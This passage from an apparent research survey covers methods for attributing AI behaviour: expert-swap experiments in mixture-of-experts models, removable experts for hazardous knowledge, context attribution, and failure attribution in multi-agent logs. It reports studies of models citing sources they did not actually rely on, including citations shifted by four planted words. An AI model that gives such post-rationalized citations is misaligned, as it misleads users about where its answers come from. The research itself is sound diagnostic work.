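The adapters in Ruan and colleagues' system are not interchangeable. The full system scored 60.2, the system without its router scored 54.1, and random routing scored 52.4. Specialized adapters can therefore lower the score if the router matches them to the wrong questions. Some of the difference may come from the outside information, which the router also chooses.

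A separate comparison on nine benchmarks removed all outside information. Using the router to choose an adapter for each question averaged 60.24, only 1.75 points more than always using the best single adapter, which averaged 58.49.

### An experiment that would support the inference

To test whether expert E holds a capability, an engineer could combine the best features of these studies into a swap experiment. It would work as follows:

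1. **Choose E from the routing record and fix the prediction in advance.** The prediction should name the task that will suffer and some unrelated tasks that should not.
2. **Swap in several substitutes.** They should match E in how often the router uses them and how large their outputs are, and they should get the same weight as E. The router's own next choice is also worth trying, because that is what the system would use if E were missing.
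3. **Replace whole paths as well as single experts.** The control should be another path of the same length, matched in the same way, because replacing many experts does some damage whatever they do.
4. **Vary what the shared layers can do.** This tests whether E did the work itself.
5. **Repeat the test on new inputs.** These should need the same capability but differ from the questions used to choose E, and from E's training examples if anyone knows them.

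Detecting a small effect takes many questions. If a swap changes 5 percent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 2.2 points with 100 questions and 0.22 points with 10,000. A test with 100 questions would clearly show a fall in accuracy from 80 to 35 percent, but not one from 80 to 79 percent.

One useful test is to replace E's output with its average over questions of the same kind. If accuracy in the system that fell to 35 returns to 78, E was mostly providing a constant signal, and other parts worked out the individual answers. Another is to leave E in place but fix the outputs of the later shared layers to what they were when the substitute was running. If the model still gives the right answer, E's effect did not depend on how those layers responded. If it doesn't, E may still have contributed, because a question might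 need E to find a fact and a later layer to turn it into a word.

A swap can also change which experts later routers select. Ye and colleagues found that the part of a token's vector that one router ignores is the best predictor of the next router's choice, and E's output can change that part. Running the swap once with the later routes free to change and once with them held fixed helps separate the effect of E from the effects of other experts.

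| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Matched substitutes do about as well as E | The answers did not depend on E in particular |
| Single swaps do little harm, but replacing the whole path does a lot | The capability depends on the path, and its experts can cover for one another |
| Accuracy falls about as much on unrelated tasks | E does general work that many tasks need |
| Accuracy falls only on the predicted task, and E's average output restores it | E provides a signal, and other parts do most of the work |
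| Accuracy falls only on the predicted task, and E's effect survives when the later layers cannot respond to it | E did much of the work itself |
| E helps on familiar questions but not on new ones | E stores particular answers |

None of the studies described here did all of this. Salomone and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance and checked unrelated subjects, but did not match the random experts for use or output size. Athmaram and colleagues matched their controls, but left removing whole paths to future work.

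### Training experts to hold a capability

Developers can also try to make the inference true by design. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted to put a model's hazardous knowledge into experts that they could remove before releasing the model. Their method, REX, starts with a finished mixture-of-experts model and adds copies of the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. It then trains the router on both kinds of text, the new experts only on hazardous text, and the original experts only on general text. The new experts are switched off during training on general text. Training penalties also push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

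For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points, while accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than 3 points. Inferring from a route that the experts supply a capability requires this kind of selective drop. A log showing that hazardous questions went through these experts is stronger evidence than the same log from an ordinary model, because the developers trained the experts to handle such questions and then measured accuracy without them.

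Some hazardous knowledge still remained in the original experts and in shared parts such as the attention layers, so Jin and colleagues used a conventional unlearning method to remove it. They then tested whether further training on ordinary data would bring the knowledge back. After 250 million tokens, accuracy on the biology test had risen from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. With the best method that only changed existing parameters, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2.

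## Retrieved documents, tools and agents in a pipeline

Many systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, or let a model work as an agent that takes a series of steps and calls tools such as a web browser. Some pass work between several agents. An engineer can delete a document or change one agent's message, then rerun the pipeline without retraining anything.

These reruns can give different answers even when nothing in the pipeline has changed, because a model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Rerunning an agent could also repeat actions it took outside the model, such as refunding a customer. A web page the agent read the first time may also have changed.

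### Context attribution

The text supplied along with a question is called the context. Context attribution gives each part of it a score for its contribution to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out the problem and a method that works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each one with probability one half.
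3. For each subset, compute the probability p that the model would give the original answer.
4. Convert each p to log(p/(1 − p)), its logit.
5. Fit a linear function that predicts the logit from the list of included sentences. The weights are the scores.

This is a linear datamodel with sentences in place of training examples. The third step computes the probability of an existing answer instead of generating a new one, so sampling randomness does not affect it, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

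The logit helps because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the logit is −4 when two key sentences are both missing, and including either one adds 3. The probability is then 0.02 with neither sentence, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both. A straight line fits the logits exactly but not the probabilities.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 subsets of them. Normally, 32 measurements cannot determine 98 weights, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a fitting method that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

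Leave-one-out would take 98 runs here, and it would miss redundant sentences. A random subset omits both of two redundant sentences about a quarter of the time, so ContextCite can credit each.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to approximate every leave-one-out effect at once. Its proof assumes that the model meets a stability condition. Other methods reuse stored calculations or substitute a smaller model.

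*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests of context attribution. One removes the top-ranked sentences and measures how far the answer's probability falls. The other is the linear datamodeling score, which takes far less computation for context than for training data. If the model learned the answer in training, every sentence may correctly get a score near zero.

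### Minimal provenance

Sometimes people only want a short passage that lets them check an answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use a language model to extract officers' names from over 3,500 police use-of-force cases and often have to read dozens of pages to check an answer.

Lin and colleagues' method, BLIP, looks for a subset of the text from which the same model gives the same or an equivalent answer. They call the subset minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. BLIP first ranks blocks of text by their relevance to the question and answer and finds a group of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer. It then tries deleting sentences from that group and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged.

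Simpler approaches often fail to reproduce the answer. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on five datasets. When they gave it only the tenth of the text most similar to the question, it repeated its original answer in 49 to 78 percent of cases. When they asked it which sentences its answer came from and gave it only those, it repeated the answer in 65 to 79 percent.

But a subset can reproduce an answer without being what the model used. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The number 3 alone has the same average, so {3} is a minimal provenance, although the calculation used all five numbers. Removing 3 from the full list leaves the average unchanged, while removing any other number changes it (without the 5, it falls to 2.5). BLIP could therefore return the only number with a leave-one-out effect of zero.

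A minimal set also may not be the smallest possible. The set {1, 2, 4, 5} counts as minimal because removing any one number changes its average, even though {1, 5} has the same average. Lin and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of their tasks met a condition that rules this out.

BLIP is recommended for tasks such as extracting names or dates, but advised against for averages. Even for a simple fact, there may be several minimal subsets, and BLIP's result does not show which one the model relied on. If the model had already learned the fact, it might give the same answer without any document.

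### Citations and reliance

Chatbots that search for documents often cite one after each sentence. A reader can check whether the document supports the claim, but not whether the model relied on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers from its training, and cites a document that agrees. Citing a document that supports an answer but wasn't its source is called post-rationalization.

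Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to an irrelevant passage. They gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question and five passages, and told it to cite one passage after each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words of that answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the model again.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

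The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. The model always output its most probable next word, so without the four words it would have repeated its original answer and citation. Three models trained further to search and answer questions did no better, and that training had rewarded correct answers rather than accurate citations.

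Another version of the experiment shows why a control is necessary. Khan and Bhuyan put the four words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The answers cited that passage at least once in 100 percent of cases without the added words and in 79 to 90 percent with them, so the high rate with the words is not evidence that they caused the citations.

The experiment measures how often four copied words can move a citation, which is slightly different from Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. The original citation of the Ledger article may have been accurate, and a citation that doesn't move may still point to a passage the model ignored. A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer becomes less likely. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on another passage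 or on its training.

### Failures in systems with several agents

When a group of agents fails at a task, the log lists what each agent did. As with a route through experts, this does not show which agent's action mattered. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models can work this out from the log.

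Who&When contains 184 logs of failed attempts at questions that require work such as browsing the web. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled separately for each question, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Each log has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. An error is decisive if correcting it, with all the earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, the earliest gets the label. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labels. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled these by discussion. They judged what a correction would have done, but did not rerun the systems to check.

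In the first tests, the best method for finding the agent was to give GPT-4o the whole log at once, which was right 53.5 percent of the time. The best method for finding the step was to show GPT-4o the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it reported. This was right 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for random guessing.

Later methods do much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced EMFA, which traces information backwards from the final failure to find up to four suspect steps. A language model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a filter called DuoTrace on successful runs. It selects the 20% of steps that look most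 unusual and passes them, along with neighbouring steps, to a language model. DuoTrace gave its best results when combined with an existing method, CORRECT.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The two methods from 2025 did not have the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
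| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| One step at a time (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT (2026) | 72.4 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 58.7 |

DuoTrace with CORRECT identified the responsible agent in 72.3 percent of all 184 logs and the responsible step in 50.0 percent. An older method, FAMAS, found the step in 41.4 percent of the hand-built system's logs, more than either of the newer methods did. But FAMAS has to run each task repeatedly and needs the correct answer.

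Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than identifying the step where the mistake occurred. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of the hand-built system's logs but the right step in only 6.9 percent.

The labels may also be wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the logs and considered the labels for 14 of them uncertain. Some runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. They found no clear error at the labelled step in seven logs.

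Newer benchmarks avoid this uncertainty by planting a known error in a run, but planted errors can leave clues. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports finding the faulty step 88.5 percent of the time on Who&When Pro, one such benchmark, after training on labelled failures, but only 27.1 percent of the time on another benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the position and wording of steps in Who&When Pro help predict the labels. In one set of logs with planted errors, the agent wrote no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time.

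### Rerunning from an edited step

An error often appears at a later step than the one that caused it. Suppose one agent looks up the length of a bridge and writes "503 feet" instead of "503 metres". A second agent correctly converts 503 feet to 153 metres, and a third puts 153 metres in the final report. The error becomes obvious only in the report, but the second and third agents handled their inputs correctly. An early mistake can also be harmless if a later agent corrects it.

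An engineer can test a suspected step by restoring the system to the moment before it, replacing the action, and letting the agents continue. If changing "feet" to "metres" leads to a correct report, the unit was a cause of the failure. But replacing the final report with the right answer would also fix the run. A successful edit therefore shows that the change was enough to repair the run, but it doesn't show that the run first went wrong at that step.

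Ma and colleagues used this approach to repair between 18 and 28 percent of the failures they tested with Magentic-One. They also found that several edits could each repair the same run, so there may be no single step to blame.

An agent may also succeed on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for this with a placebo. They collected 62 failures of small models doing office work for a simulated online shop, and asked larger models to choose one step in each and replace the action. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the new action and five times with its own original action. The score, in percentage points, is

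repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, an agent sent a customer a faulty email at step 43. The original email led to success in one of five continuations, while the replacements from seven models each led to success in all five. Those models scored 80, the increase in success rate in percentage points. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the successes from three in five to none, so it scored −60.

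Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, so one successful rerun after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped.

Canale and Soulis also made one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, always choose the last step, where failures often become visible. Its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. They removed any free-text explanation from the replacement action to keep the models from passing on the answer.

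Some failures have no decisive step, meaning a mistake that makes success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to look for one in 596 failures of customer-service agents and found it in only 66 (11.1 percent). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. The convention in those cases is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67 to 96 percent of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures where replay confirmed a decisive step.

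### Restoring the state

These tests require the engineer to be able to restore the system to its exact earlier state. Rerunning the whole task is a poor substitute because the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes. Saving a copy of the system's state can also fail in a way that is easy to miss.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved copies of 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued from it using fixed rules instead of a language model. The five continuations always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

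The copies had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, every continuation matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another, or checking only whether the task succeeded, would have missed the problem, since the final result was the same in every case.

Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers. An engineer can instead run many continuations with and without the edit and compare how often they succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend also checking that unedited continuations from the restored state behave like continuations of the live run.

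The engineer also has to decide whether to change only what the agent reads or the outside world as well. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer and later fails its task. If the engineer deletes the refund from the agent's history but leaves the money with the customer, they are testing how the agent behaves when its records don't match the world. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to restart from before the refund.
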